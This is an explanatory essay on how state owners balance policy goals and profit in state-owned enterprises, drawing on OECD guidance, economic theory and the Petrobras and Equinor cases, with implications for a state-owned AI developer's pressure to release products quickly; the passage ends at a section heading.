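# State-owned enterprises between policy goals and profit targets, and what they suggest about a state-owned AI developer

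## What state owners ask of their companies and how they enforce it

A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a government-controlled company that sells goods or services. Common examples are railways, postal services, power grids and oil companies. In 2023, 126 of the world's 500 largest companies were state-owned, up from 34 in 2000, according to *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries that writes the main international standard on how governments should run such companies.

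That standard is the OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), usually known as the SOE Guidelines. Under its definition, a state controls a company if it holds most of the voting rights or has equivalent power, such as the right to appoint most of the board or the chief executive. A minority stake can therefore be enough if it comes with veto rights or a shareholders' agreement. Ordinary regulation and temporary takeovers during a bankruptcy normally do not count as control.

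According to the OECD commentary on the Guidelines, governments own companies to deliver public services, operate natural monopolies (industries such as rail networks, where competition is not practical), and pursue strategic aims such as keeping an industry in national hands or propping up a failing company that the economy depends on. Many of these companies also have to earn money, which gives them a dual mandate, an instruction to pursue both financial results and policy goals. The two often conflict, as when a railway gives up profit to keep a rural line open. How governments and managers have settled such conflicts bears on whether state ownership would relieve a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) of the pressure to release products quickly.

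### Policy objectives and service obligations

A company's policy goals take two forms. A public policy objective is a non-financial goal that the state assigns to an enterprise it owns, such as energy security or regional development. A public service obligation is a specific service that an enterprise must provide even where doing so is unprofitable. The OECD's *Public policy objectives of state‑owned enterprises* (Irmscher and Denis, 2026) illustrates the difference with passenger rail, where affordable mobility for all citizens is an objective and a duty to run trains on rural routes, at regulated fares and with a minimum frequency, is an obligation. In telecoms, digital inclusion is an objective, and a duty to offer every household broadband at a regulated price is an obligation.

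The distinction matters mostly because it determines who pays. Under the OECD Guidelines, governments should identify each service obligation, keep its costs and revenue apart from the rest of the business, and cover the net cost with separate, proportionate and public funding. If a rural line costs 10 million a year to run and brings in 4 million in fares, the state should pay the net cost of 6 million. If it pays less, the company has to cover the gap with fares from other lines or money meant for investment. If it pays more, the company can use the surplus to undercut private competitors. In Croatia and Spain, the state claws back any overpayment after an audit of the actual costs, according to the OECD paper of 2026. Outside its service obligations, the company should earn returns comparable to those of private competitors.

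Broad objectives, by contrast, have no separately calculated cost. Governments generally expect companies to fund them from their own commercial revenue, yet most of the governments in the OECD survey reported that strategic interests often override commercial considerations. A company can thus spend heavily on "industrial development" without anyone having worked out what the goal costs or who agreed to pay for it. Objectives can also conflict with each other. An energy company told to switch to clean energy and to keep supply secure and affordable may have to keep its fossil-fuel plants running for years.

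Disclosure is the OECD's other main remedy. The Guidelines call for public disclosure of each company's objectives, how far it has met them, and the costs and funding of its service obligations. When a policy objective could materially affect a company's results, private shareholders and the public should have adequate information about it at all times.

Practice falls well short of this. Only 53% of the jurisdictions in the OECD's 2024 comparison have an ownership policy, a document in which the government explains why it owns companies and what it wants from them. Of the 44 jurisdictions in OECD data on commercial SOEs, all but Canada ask at least some of these companies to carry a service obligation. But only 20 of the 44 require all or most of the companies to keep separate accounts for those services, and nine don't require it at all. Eleven of 43 jurisdictions, including Australia and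 Brazil, have no requirement to compensate the companies adequately for the services. The OECD also notes that in some countries it is hard for outsiders to find the letters in which ministers set out their expectations.

These figures probably make the governments look better than they are, because much of the information comes from questionnaires the governments filled in themselves. The survey behind the 2026 paper also covered 26 countries, but not China, Brazil or Saudi Arabia, so it is a better guide to what careful owners try to do than to how the largest state companies operate.

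### Five levers

A government that wants something from its company has five main ways of getting it: scorecards, appointments, dividends, price orders and access to capital.

State owners use scorecards to turn their goals into indicators and grade managers on them. In Korea, the finance ministry and the supervising ministry oversee the indicators jointly, and financial results count for more in companies legally classed as public enterprises than in quasi-governmental institutions, according to the OECD. SASAC, the government body that owns and assesses China's central state-owned enterprises, also uses a scorecard. Norway instead encourages boards to write their own indicators, though the state may challenge both the indicators and the results. The OECD also found that service obligations usually come with concrete indicators in a contract, while broad objectives are harder to turn into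 numbers. Scorecards are therefore likely to be most precise about the goals that were easiest to specify.

Appointments give the state a less visible way to influence its companies. A chief executive who expects the minister to choose the next one can tell what the minister wants without a written target. To limit this influence, the Guidelines call for boards to have the power to appoint and remove the chief executive, and for politicians who can influence a company's operating conditions to be kept off its board. In Norway, if a company performs poorly for years and talks with the board do not fix it, the state can take this into account when it votes at the general meeting.

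State owners take cash out of their companies through dividends. Some states set a minimum payout ratio, which is the share of profit that a company pays to its shareholders. Others, such as Australia and New Zealand, set dividends so that the company keeps a target credit rating. A high payout leaves less for investment, and the OECD warns that excessive dividends can stop a company from operating efficiently. Lithuania may exempt a company from dividends in exceptional cases where the company's objectives concern national security.

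A price order sets what the company may charge. Italy and Costa Rica, for example, report obligations on their energy companies to keep prices stable or affordable. The company can claim compensation if the order is a service obligation, but it bears the lost income itself if a ministry gives the order by phone.

Finally, states can control their companies through access to capital. Korean state companies must undergo a feasibility study before the finance ministry approves a new investment project or a capital injection, which lets the ministry decide what gets built. States can also favour their companies by helping them borrow. In 31 of 42 jurisdictions the state may guarantee its companies' commercial debt, and only six reported mechanisms to prevent preferential credit.

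These levers can work against each other. One ministry may want a large dividend while another wants low prices, and a third may want a new network in the provinces. The OECD commentary warns that contradictory objectives tend to make the state either a passive owner or one that interferes in decisions it should leave to the company.

### Why losses continue and who chooses the tasks

The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the best-known account of how state ownership affects financial discipline. In socialist economies, he saw firms lose money year after year and stay open because the state covered their losses. He called the expectation of such rescues a soft budget constraint. It weakens the pressure to make a profit, because managers who count on a rescue behave differently long before they need one.

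Even a sensible government can have reason to keep paying. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin 1996) defines the problem as one of timing: the enterprise can extract more money after the fact than anyone would have thought efficient at the start. In an invented example, a ministry puts 100 million into a project that should return 120 million. The project runs over budget, and finishing it will now take another 80 million and return only 90 million. The ministry would have refused had it known this at the start, because the total cost of 180 million is twice the return. But the first 100 million cannot be recovered, so spending 80 million to get 90 million is now better than stopping. A manager who expects this has little reason to prevent the overrun. The ministry could solve the problem by promising never to add money to a project, but the manager knows it would have reason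 to break the promise.

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) surveys this and other explanations, some of which have nothing to do with economic return. In a model by Robinson and Torvik, politicians knowingly fund bad projects that they expect to bail out later, because the continuing flow of money secures the votes of the people who run the projects.

An OECD study of industrial sectors, summarised in the OECD's 2024 report, found that enterprises with at least 25% government ownership received two to three times as much government support, relative to their size, as competitors with a smaller government stake. This does not prove that their budgets are soft, because part of the support may pay for things the state asked them to do.

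And it is hard to tell which part. That difficulty is the starting point for Tan and Lin (1999), in *Policy Burdens, Accountability, and the Soft Budget Constraint*. A policy burden is the cost to an enterprise of tasks the state imposes, such as keeping surplus workers or selling below cost. The argument runs as follows:

1. The state imposes a burden, and the company loses money because of it.
2. Since the state caused that loss, it is responsible for covering it.
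3. The company also loses money through bad management, and only the manager knows how the total divides.
4. The manager blames the burden for all of it. The state cannot show otherwise, so it pays for all of it.

If a company loses 30 million to its policy burden and 20 million to waste, the state ends up paying all 50 million. On this account, the burden softens the company's budget, and ownership matters less because a private company with the same burden could also blame it for all its losses. The state can either lift the burden or price it in advance, as the OECD's rules on separate accounts and net-cost compensation attempt to do.

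Tan and Lin treat the state as a reasonably honest owner that lacks information, whereas in Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994), a politician and a manager bargain with each other and neither represents the taxpayer. The politician gains support if the company employs more people than it needs, but the manager would rather not hire them because their wages reduce profit. So the politician offers a subsidy from the treasury, and the manager hires the workers if the subsidy makes up for the cost. *Political influence in transition economies* (2009) likewise describes firms that accept public subsidies and in return cede part of their control over employment decisions to politicians. A manager can also bribe the politician to leave the company alone.

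Ownership affects who has to pay whom. The manager must offer something to avoid taking on extra workers if the politician controls hiring, while the politician must offer something to get them hired if the manager controls it. Selling the company therefore does not end the bargaining as long as the politician can hand out subsidies. Shleifer and Vishny were interested in cases where the politician wanted jobs, but the same model would fit a politician who wanted a low fuel price or a network opened before an election.

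Billon and Gillanders (2015) at least partly tested the model in *State Ownership and Corruption*. From a simplified version, they predicted that firms with more state ownership pay less in bribes. In their full sample, a one percent increase in state ownership was associated with a $125 reduction in a firm's total annual informal payments. This correlation fits the prediction about bribes, but it does not show how far political tasks crowd out commercial ones.

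Better accounting would help a great deal if Tan and Lin are right. But if Shleifer and Vishny are right, the politician prefers unclear accounts, and restricting the politician's access to the subsidy would be more useful.

### What happens to the work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) helps explain how managers spend their time once the targets are set. In jobs with several tasks, people rewarded for the measured ones tend to neglect those that are hard to measure. This is the multitask problem. If a factory pays workers by the piece and cannot easily check quality, it gets more pieces of worse quality. Even if it can check quality, the workers may neglect the machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test and drop curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught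 in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

In the formal model an agent (here, the manager) chooses how much effort t to put into each task, at a private cost C(t). The principal (the owner) receives a benefit B(t) but sees only noisy signals of the effort, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. Pay is a fixed sum β plus a reward α for each signal. The best contract maximises

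B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that the manager will choose whatever effort maximises αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The last term in the contract problem is the cost of risk: r measures how much the manager dislikes uncertain pay, and Σ describes how noisy the signals are. If a task produces only a very noisy signal, rewarding it makes pay close to a lottery, so the best reward for that task is near zero. Any strong reward on another task will then draw attention away from it.

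Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus, even if one of the tasks can be measured well. They also find that it helps to split the work, so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else has the rest.

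An illustration with invented numbers shows what this could mean for an AI company. A manager has 100 hours to divide among paid products, a rollout that the government wants for policy reasons, and safety testing. The owner gives each task a weight w, and the manager divides the hours h to maximise

w₁√h₁ + w₂√h₂ + w₃√h₃, where h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 100.

The square roots represent diminishing returns, meaning the tenth hour on a task adds less to the score than the first. At the best division of hours, one more hour would add the same amount to the score on every task that gets any time, so w/(2√h) is equal across those tasks. Hours are therefore proportional to squared weights: hᵢ = 100 × wᵢ² / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

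| Weights: products / rollout / safety | Hours on products | Hours on rollout | Hours on safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 30 / 70 / 0 | 15.5 | 84.5 | 0 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 23.7 | 65.8 | 10.5 |

The top row resembles a commercial owner and the middle row a political one. Replacing the profit target with a policy target moves 69 hours from products to the rollout but adds none to safety testing. The manager spends time on testing only when the owner gives it a weight of its own, and even then a fifth of the total weight produces only about a tenth of the hours. The owner also needs some way to measure the testing, and a poor measure would give the manager a reason to do what the South Carolina teacher did.

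The zeros are too low, because most managers would do some safety testing without being told to. Suppose this manager privately gives safety a weight of 10, in addition to whatever the owner rewards. With the owner's weights of 70 and 30 on the other two tasks, safety testing now gets 1.7 hours. If the owner cuts those weights to 7 and 3, it gets 63 hours. This illustrates Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives. It assumes that the manager really cares about safety and still works the full 100 hours when little depends on the result. A soft budget constraint gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Still, the example suggests that how strongly an owner rewards its targets matters at least as much as whether they are commercial or political.

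### Would a state owner be in less of a hurry?

Pressure to ship is any incentive to release or deploy a product sooner than its developer would choose on safety grounds. Money is one source of this pressure for a private AI developer. The company pays for computing power and staff well before a new model earns anything, so it depends on customers and investors. Testing for an extra three months delays the new model's revenue by three months and may make it harder to raise money in the next funding round.

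Competition adds to this, particularly if managers and investors expect the leading company to take most of the market. To them, a small delay can look extremely expensive, because a late product might lose the market and not just some sales. Each company then has a reason to hurry, even if the expectation is wrong and all of them would prefer a slower pace.

State ownership might reduce the commercial pressure on an AI developer. A treasury can wait longer for its money than a venture investor can, and a company that expects the state to cover its losses can afford to miss a quarter's sales. This soft budget constraint is usually a defect, but here it would allow more time for testing. The state also bears some of the cost if a product harms the public, which gives it a reason to prioritize safety that a private shareholder may lack.

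The rival prediction is that public stakes in AI companies would change who sets the deadlines without removing the pressure to meet them. A minister may want a national rollout before an election, or may want to be ahead of a foreign rival, and the five levers give the state ways to insist. The slack that a soft budget creates need not go to safety either. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the politician pays the subsidy to get something in return.

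Both predictions follow from reasonable assumptions about what the owner wants, so theory alone can't settle which is closer to the truth. The records of state companies in oil, cars, telecoms and rail can help, because those companies have faced versions of the same choice. A company that used its freedom from commercial targets to go more slowly or carefully where private competitors rushed would support the first prediction, while one that sped up on government orders and did worse on something the government wasn't measuring would support the second. Both could also be partly right, if commercial pressure falls and political pressure replaces most of it.

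## Petrobras: fuel prices and investment under a controlling state shareholder

Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil and gas company, supplies most of the country's fuel, so any government worried about inflation will be tempted to use it to hold down prices. The federal government holds just over half of the voting common shares. Petrobras has also issued billions of preferred shares, which mostly carry no votes but have priority for dividends. Across both classes, the state and its development bank own only about 37% of the capital, and private investors in Brazil and abroad own the rest.

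The state's votes let it choose who runs the company. In April 2026 shareholders elected Guilherme Mello, a planning ministry official, to chair the board. Of its 11 members, the government nominated six, minority investors chose four and employees chose one, according to Particle News' *Petrobras Shareholders Elect Guilherme Mello to Lead Board*. The board formally appoints the chief executive, but in practice Brazil's president picks the candidate.

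If Petrobras gives up profit to keep fuel cheap, the state bears 37% of the loss as a shareholder and private investors bear 63%. Lower profits also reduce company tax, which shifts some of the cost back to the treasury, but the government can still help motorists largely at private investors' expense. Losses on a refinery that will never earn back its cost are shared in the same way.

### Cheap fuel and a huge building programme, 2011–2014

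President Dilma Rousseff's government wanted Petrobras to keep fuel prices low while rapidly developing the pre-salt fields, large oil deposits under a thick layer of salt off the southeast coast. Both goals were expensive. The government wanted low prices because inflation was close to the upper limit of the central bank's target range. Finance minister Guido Mantega, who was worried about inflation, chaired the Petrobras board, which oversaw fuel prices, so the government hardly needed to issue a price order.

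Petrobras could not refine enough petrol and diesel to meet growing demand, so it imported the rest at world prices and sold it for less. For example, using invented numbers, if it bought a litre abroad for 1.60 reais and sold it for 1.40, it lost 20 centavos. If it refined a litre from its own crude for 1.00 and sold it at the same price, it made 40 centavos, which was 20 less than it would have made at the world price. Estimates of the policy's cost usually include both the loss on imports and the forgone profit on domestic fuel, although only the first appears as a loss in the accounts.

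Such estimates for 2011 to 2014 range from about 60 to 100 billion reais, or roughly $30–50 billion at the exchange rates of the time, depending on the benchmark price. In 2012 the government gave the company some relief by cutting a federal fuel tax to zero, which let Petrobras charge more without raising prices at the pump. But the government could not cut the tax any further, and the gap with world prices remained.

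Petrobras's investment plan for 2013 to 2017 was about $237 billion, one of the largest corporate spending programmes in the world. Two policies made it harder to invest more slowly or cheaply. A 2010 law required Petrobras to operate every new pre-salt field the government auctioned and hold a stake of at least 30%, so it could not leave any of them entirely to competitors. Local content rules required it to buy much of its equipment from Brazilian suppliers, partly to build up the country's shipyards.

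Net debt rose from about $37 billion at the end of 2010 to about $106 billion at the end of 2014. The fuel policy could account for 40% to 70% of that $69 billion increase. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because taxes and dividends would have absorbed part of the extra revenue. Investment explains most of the rest. Lenders kept financing the company, probably in part because they expected the state to rescue it if necessary, which is how a soft budget constraint works.

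Cost control at Petrobras suffered. The company first expected the Abreu e Lima refinery in the northeast to cost about $2.5 billion, but by 2014 the cost had passed $18 billion. That year, the police investigation known as Lava Jato (Car Wash) began to uncover a cartel of contractors that overcharged Petrobras and shared the money with its executives and with politicians. In its 2014 accounts, the company wrote off 6.2 billion reais for these overpayments and about 44 billion more for assets that were worth less than it had recorded.

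Political parties had placed their own people in senior posts and private construction firms paid the bribes, so the policy targets alone don't explain the bribery. Still, the episode fits the multitask problem, because the government could easily see the price of petrol and the number of ships on order, but it took a criminal investigation to reveal what the contracts should have cost. The episode also counts against the idea that a company under less pressure to make a profit will take more time, since Petrobras was under less pressure and built faster than it could afford.

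### Market prices, a strike and the dismissals that followed

In October 2016, under a new government and a new chief executive, Pedro Parente, Petrobras began to base its fuel prices on import parity, the cost of importing the same fuel, including freight, port charges and a margin. From July 2017 it could change prices daily. The policy ended the losses on imports and made it easier to pay down debt, but it passed every rise in the oil price and every fall in the real directly to drivers.

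In May 2018 truckers blocked roads across Brazil for about ten days, and cities ran short of fuel and food. Petrobras first cut diesel prices by 10% for 15 days at its own expense. The government then promised truckers a cut of 46 centavos a litre, with 16 centavos coming from lower taxes and 30 from a subsidy to fuel suppliers. Parente resigned as chief executive on 1 June. Four of the next six chief executives lost their jobs after disputes with the president.

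| Chief executive | In office | How the term ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pedro Parente | 2016–2018 | Resigned after the truckers' strike |
| Roberto Castello Branco | 2019–2021 | President Jair Bolsonaro replaced him after fuel price rises |
| Joaquim Silva e Luna | 2021–2022 | Bolsonaro replaced him after a large price rise |
| José Mauro Coelho | April–June 2022 | Bolsonaro announced a replacement after about 40 days |
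| Jean Paul Prates | 2023–2024 | President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva dismissed him after a dispute over dividends |

Bolsonaro's dismissals did not quickly hold down fuel prices. Silva e Luna kept import parity, and in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Petrobras raised diesel prices by about 25% and petrol prices by about 19%. Coelho raised diesel prices again within weeks of taking over. The government and Congress then suspended federal fuel taxes and capped state fuel tax rates. Investors still took the dismissals seriously. When Bolsonaro announced in February 2021 that he would replace Castello Branco, Petrobras shares fell by about a fifth in one day.

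Lula, who returned to office in January 2023, changed the pricing policy itself. In May 2023 Petrobras replaced import parity with two looser reference points: the price at which a customer could buy fuel elsewhere, and what Petrobras could earn from its next best use of the fuel, such as exporting it. The company no longer follows a timetable for price changes. Outsiders could use the old formula to calculate roughly what the price should be and notice when it was too low. Under the new policy, they can rarely tell whether a low price is a business decision or a political favour.

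The next fight was over dividends. In March 2024 the board put about 44 billion reais that it could have paid as extra dividends into a reserve. Government figures who wanted the cash for investment welcomed this, but the finance ministry could have used the state's share to reduce the budget deficit. Private shareholders sold, and the shares fell by about 10% in a day. The government relented in April, and shareholders approved paying out about half the money. Lula still dismissed Prates, the chief executive, in May, as reported in Bloomberg's *Brazil President Lula fires Petrobras CEO after dividend dispute*, and chose Magda Chambriard to succeed him. Lula's allies had also complained that Prates was too slow to order ships and expand refineries. In November the board approved another 20 billion reais in extra dividends and took 15.6 billion of it from the reserve, so after eight months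 most of the withheld money had gone to shareholders.

### The oil shock of 2026

Petrobras faced the same problem in an election year when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Crude passed $100 a barrel as the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Diesel Tax Cut Offset by Oil Export Levy in War Package*. On 12 March Lula abolished the federal taxes on diesel, worth 32 centavos a litre, and offered producers and importers a subsidy. León (2026) reported in *Lula scraps tax, subsidizes diesel to curb oil hike* that they had to prove consumers received the benefit. The subsidy was worth another 32 centavos, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Brazil Announces Package of Measures to Curb Fuel Price Increases* (2026).

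The Petrobras board joined the programme the same day. In its filing, Petrobras (2026) stressed that participation was optional and compatible with the company's interests. It also restated its policy of shielding domestic prices from short-term swings in the oil price and the exchange rate.

Two days later Petrobras raised the price of diesel for distributors by 38 centavos a litre, or roughly 12%, its first change in 311 days, according to chemXplore's *Petrobras Adjusts Diesel Prices* (2026). With the subsidy, Petrobras stood to receive 70 centavos more per litre than before. Diesel at the pump is 85% petroleum diesel and 15% biodiesel, so the increase there was about 32 centavos, and the tax cut offset most of it. The state thus used a published programme to give the company a higher price while sparing drivers most of the increase.

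Cooking gas went less smoothly. In early April Petrobras auctioned some at prices Lula considered too high, and he said the government would try to annul the sale. He cited "guidance" from the government and the company not to raise the price, but the company's internal rules required it to make a profit on fuel, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Lula wanted to cancel Petrobras' liquefied gas auction* (2026). chemXplore's *Petrobras names Angélica Laureano to executive board* (2026) reports that within days the board removed Claudio Schlosser, the director responsible for sales. The timing suggests but does not prove that the auction and his removal were connected. By August the state was also compensating the company for cooking gas and petrol, according to Petrobras (2026).

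Petrov (2026) reported in *Petrobras Diesel Subsidy Passes US$900 Million in 2026* that Petrobras had received about 4.7 billion reais in diesel subsidies by late July. But the payments did not keep up with market prices. On 22 September the fuel importers' association, Abicom, calculated that Petrobras was selling diesel at a record 3.38 reais a litre below import parity. A subsidy measure worth 1.12 reais a litre was due to expire that week, according to Costa (2026) in *Diesel tem defasagem de 3,38 reais*.

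By these figures, Petrobras lost 2.26 reais on a litre if it imported it at the parity price, sold it at its list price and collected only the 1.12 reais. Abicom expected imports of 870 million litres in September, 40% of them by Petrobras, according to InfoMoney's *Risco de restrição pontual de diesel volta ao radar* (2026). At that loss per litre, Petrobras's 348 million litres would cost it nearly 800 million reais in a month, of which private shareholders would bear about 500 million before tax. This rough estimate may well be too high, because Brazil ran more than one diesel subsidy programme and Abicom's members want Petrobras to charge more. But it leaves out the profit that Petrobras gave up on diesel from its own refineries, a much larger volume.

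Low prices also made private imports unprofitable. Brazil imports part of its diesel, so when private importers withdraw, Petrobras has to import more at a loss or some regions may run short. InfoMoney reported that the risk of local shortages had returned by mid-September.

The gap reached 3.53 reais on 23 October, more than the subsidy covered, and traders expected Petrobras to raise prices after the election on 25 October, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Defasagem do diesel nas refinarias da Petrobras ultrapassa subvenção* (2026). Their expectation reflected their view of the company's motives, which could have been wrong. By 28 October, the government had extended the subsidies, making an increase less urgent, but banks still considered the price far from international levels, according to Rizério's *Petrobras terá que reajustar diesel?* (2026). A 1.40-real subsidy on imported diesel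 ended in mid-November, and the head of Abicom predicted higher prices at the pump, according to Erlich's *Preço do diesel vai subir com fim de subsídio às importações* (2026).

Petrobras remained profitable despite this. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 124.8 billion reais, up 32% on a year earlier, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lucro da Petrobras cresce 21,5% no terceiro trimestre, para R$ 39,7 bilhões* (2026). The company's oil production far exceeds its diesel imports, so high crude prices raise its profit even when it sells fuel cheaply. The price policy therefore reduced a windfall in 2026, whereas in 2011–2014 it added to the burden of an investment programme that Petrobras could not finance from its own cash.

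### More investment, and dividends that depend on it

On 23 November 2026 the board approved a new five-year plan to invest $122 billion and raise oil output to 2.9 million barrels a day, 200,000 to 300,000 more than in the previous plan, according to Agência Brasil's *Petrobras prevê investimentos de US$ 122 bilhões entre 2027 e 2031* (2026). The company will spend $10 billion on exploration, including about 50 wells. Chambriard promised to choose only projects that would make money even in bad conditions.

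The new total is 12% higher than the previous plan's $109 billion. Offshore Technology noted that the previous plan was the first to cut the five-year budget since Lula's return. That plan assumed much lower oil prices than those of 2026. The recent plans have therefore followed the market to some extent, as a private company's would, but the government also pushed for investment. In November 2025 the president vetoed a new formula for oil royalties, and the energy minister called the veto "a way to push Petrobras to maintain its investments", according to Argus Media. Petrobras did keep a large deepwater project in the northeast that the minister had mentioned.

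Higher investment at Petrobras directly reduces dividends. Under the company's policy, shareholders receive 45% of free cash flow as long as gross debt stays within the limit in the current plan (Petrobras, 2026). The share was 60% until the board lowered it in July 2023. Free cash flow is roughly the cash from operations minus investment, so another billion reais of investment reduces the dividend by 450 million, of which about 280 million would have gone to private shareholders. A government that prefers ships and refineries to dividends can therefore redirect the money through the investment plan without changing the dividend policy.

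So far, the investment plan has not deprived shareholders of dividends. It includes more than 300 billion reais in payments to them by 2031, alongside 723 billion in investment (Grandi, 2026, *Petrobras prevê investir R$ 723 bi*). The company also surprised the market with an extra dividend of 15.6 billion, but the jump in spending worried analysts (Rizério, 2026, *Petrobras eleva investimentos e surpreende com dividendo extra*). Projections cited in *Petrobras prepara plano de cerca de US$ 123 bilhões* (Costa, 2026) pointed to tighter cash and less room for dividends in 2027. Even so, the plan is about half the size of the one for 2013 to 2017, and the debt limit gives shareholders and lenders a warning they lacked then.

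### Did the legal safeguards hold?

Congress passed the State Companies Law in June 2016, after the Lava Jato scandal. The law lets a state company accept a task on terms that no private firm would face, but only if a law or regulation defines the task and a contract with a public body sets it out. The company must also publish the costs separately. The law bars ministers, party leaders and people who recently worked on election campaigns from the boards of state companies.

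Petrobras added a stronger rule to its bylaws in 2017. If the government directs the company to sell fuel or build something on worse than market terms, the state must pay the difference every year. Board committees, one of which includes directors chosen by minority shareholders, assess whether the terms are worse. This is close to the OECD's rule on net-cost compensation. Shareholders amended the bylaw article containing this rule, along with several others, in April 2025 (Petrobras, 2025).

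The rules on money worked fairly well when the government acted openly. In 2018 and again in 2026, it created subsidies by law, published the amount per litre and paid it. The fuel regulator, ANP, had released 7 billion reais to diesel suppliers by the end of July 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Subvenção ao diesel após guerra no Irã já custa R$ 7 bilhões* (2026). In 2021 and 2022, the rules probably also helped managers resist Bolsonaro, because they could point to a legal duty to charge market prices.

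The rules on appointing and removing leaders were weaker. The law did not stop Bolsonaro from replacing three chief executives in 16 months. In 2023 a Supreme Court judge suspended the ban on political appointees, and the government used the suspension to fill board seats. A federal court temporarily removed one of the new directors, Sergio Machado Rezende, in 2024, according to The Brazilian Report. The full Supreme Court restored the ban that May but let those already appointed stay.

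The bylaw's largest omission is pressure that never becomes an order. It entitles Petrobras to compensation when the state directs it to charge less, but since 2023 the company has been able to describe almost any price as its own commercial strategy. In September 2026, subsidies covered only part of the diesel price gap, and Petrobras had no obvious claim to compensation for the rest because it had no published order to cite. Petrobras may have had business reasons for charging less, such as keeping customers and avoiding sudden price changes, but it is hard to believe that a private refiner with most of the market would give up so much per litre for them. Lula's "guidance" on cooking gas was in substance a direction, though he gave it in a television interview and not in a contract.

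A similar rule for a state-owned AI developer would have the same weakness. It could compensate the company when a minister ordered a rollout in writing, but it would do little to stop a chief executive from rushing a release because their predecessor was fired for being slow.

### The government's case and the minority shareholders' case

Lula defended the March 2026 package as a way to keep the war from raising truckers' costs and, through freight, the price of beans and onions. Besides election politics, there is an economic argument for the package. Petrobras pumps most of its oil in Brazil, and a war in the Gulf does not make that oil much more expensive to produce. On this view, the extra profit is a windfall from a national resource, and Brazilians have a better claim to it than a foreign pension fund. Private investors also knew that the state controlled the company when they bought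 their shares, and presumably paid less for them as a result.

The government can also cite Petrobras's investment record in its defence. The pre-salt fields, which Petrobras developed quickly, now provide most of its output and much of the profit that shareholders complain about losing. A more cautious company might have avoided the debt crisis but would probably have had less oil to sell in 2026. The government cannot defend the refineries this way, because haste and inflated contracts left little of comparable value there.

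Minority shareholders mostly object to how the government keeps diesel cheap. They argue that if the country wants cheap diesel, it should pay for it through the budget, where Congress can see the cost and taxpayers share it. The oil industry association IBP (2026) called for prices in line with international markets and described the March increase as only a partial response to the supply problem. It also opposed an export tax on crude. Governments may avoid the budget route because it is expensive. *On the short-term altar* (Schwartsman, Pinotti and Brandao, 2026) estimated that the March tax cut and subsidy would cost 43.2 billion reais over a full year.

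Even the open subsidy was less generous to Petrobras than it looked. The government imposed a 12% tax on crude exports to pay for the package, so Petrobras, as Brazil's largest oil producer, helped finance its own compensation. The tax also suited the government better than a dividend would have, because the treasury keeps all of it. For the state to receive one real in dividends, Petrobras has to pay out about 2.70 reais, since private investors receive their share too.

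The shareholders have the better argument about who should pay, and in March 2026 the government largely accepted it by putting a subsidy in the budget. By the autumn, the company was again bearing part of the cost. A government with most of the votes but a minority of the capital in an AI developer would also be tempted to make the company pay, because outside investors would bear most of the cost of any service the government wanted cheaper or sooner. Buying out those investors would end the conflict, but it would also remove the shareholders with the strongest reason to object.

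## Equinor: a state oil company told to earn a return

The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil and gas company, known as Statoil until 2018. Brazil's government controls Petrobras with a smaller stake and has used the company to hold down fuel prices. Norway's written policy, by contrast, is to leave business decisions and the choice of chief executive to the board, and to ask the company for a good return. Norway is therefore one of the likelier places to find state ownership relieving a company of commercial pressure without adding political pressure, if that is possible.

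### How Norway separates the owner from the regulator

In Norway, the energy ministry makes oil policy, a technical agency oversees how companies use the resources, and Equinor produces oil and gas for profit. The state founded the agency and Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972, and the agency took the name Norwegian Offshore Directorate in 2024, according to the directorate's *About us* page. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2010), in *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, credit this division of roles with reducing conflicts of interest and letting Statoil concentrate on business while other agencies regulated it.

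The separation took decades to complete. In 2001 the state listed Statoil on the stock exchange and sold it 15% of the oil and gas assets that the state owned directly. It also set up another company, Petoro, to manage the state's remaining direct holdings, according to KeyFacts Energy. But the petroleum ministry still managed the state's shares in Equinor while ruling on cases that affected the company. EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership* reports that the government moved the shares to the trade and industry ministry after criticism in parliament.

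Norway adopted its return goal after some expensive failures. From the 1940s to the 1980s, the state often put jobs, national production and regional development ahead of efficiency and then covered the losses, according to the Norwegian Government's *Why the State is an owner*, part of a 2022 white paper. In 1946, parliament approved a state ironworks, Norsk Jernverk, to make the country more self-sufficient in steel. By 1988 the company was unprofitable, and parliament gave up ownership and allocated 983 million kroner for restructuring.

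The white paper sorts state companies by what the state wants from them. Category 1 companies mainly compete with other firms, and the state's goal for them is "the highest possible return over time in a sustainable manner". Category 2 companies mostly do not compete and pursue policy goals as efficiently as possible. In 2022, the first category had 21 companies and the second had 46, according to the Norwegian Government's *New report to the Storting on state ownership* (the Storting is the parliament).

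The government also explains why it owns a stake in each company. According to the Norwegian Government's *What the State owns*, Equinor is in Category 1, and the state owns its stake to keep the head office of a leading energy company in Norway. Just over one-third would normally be enough for that, but the state needs a majority because Equinor also sells the state's oil and gas together with its own. Equinor therefore still has policy tasks, but they are narrow and publicly stated.

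### What the ministry can decide

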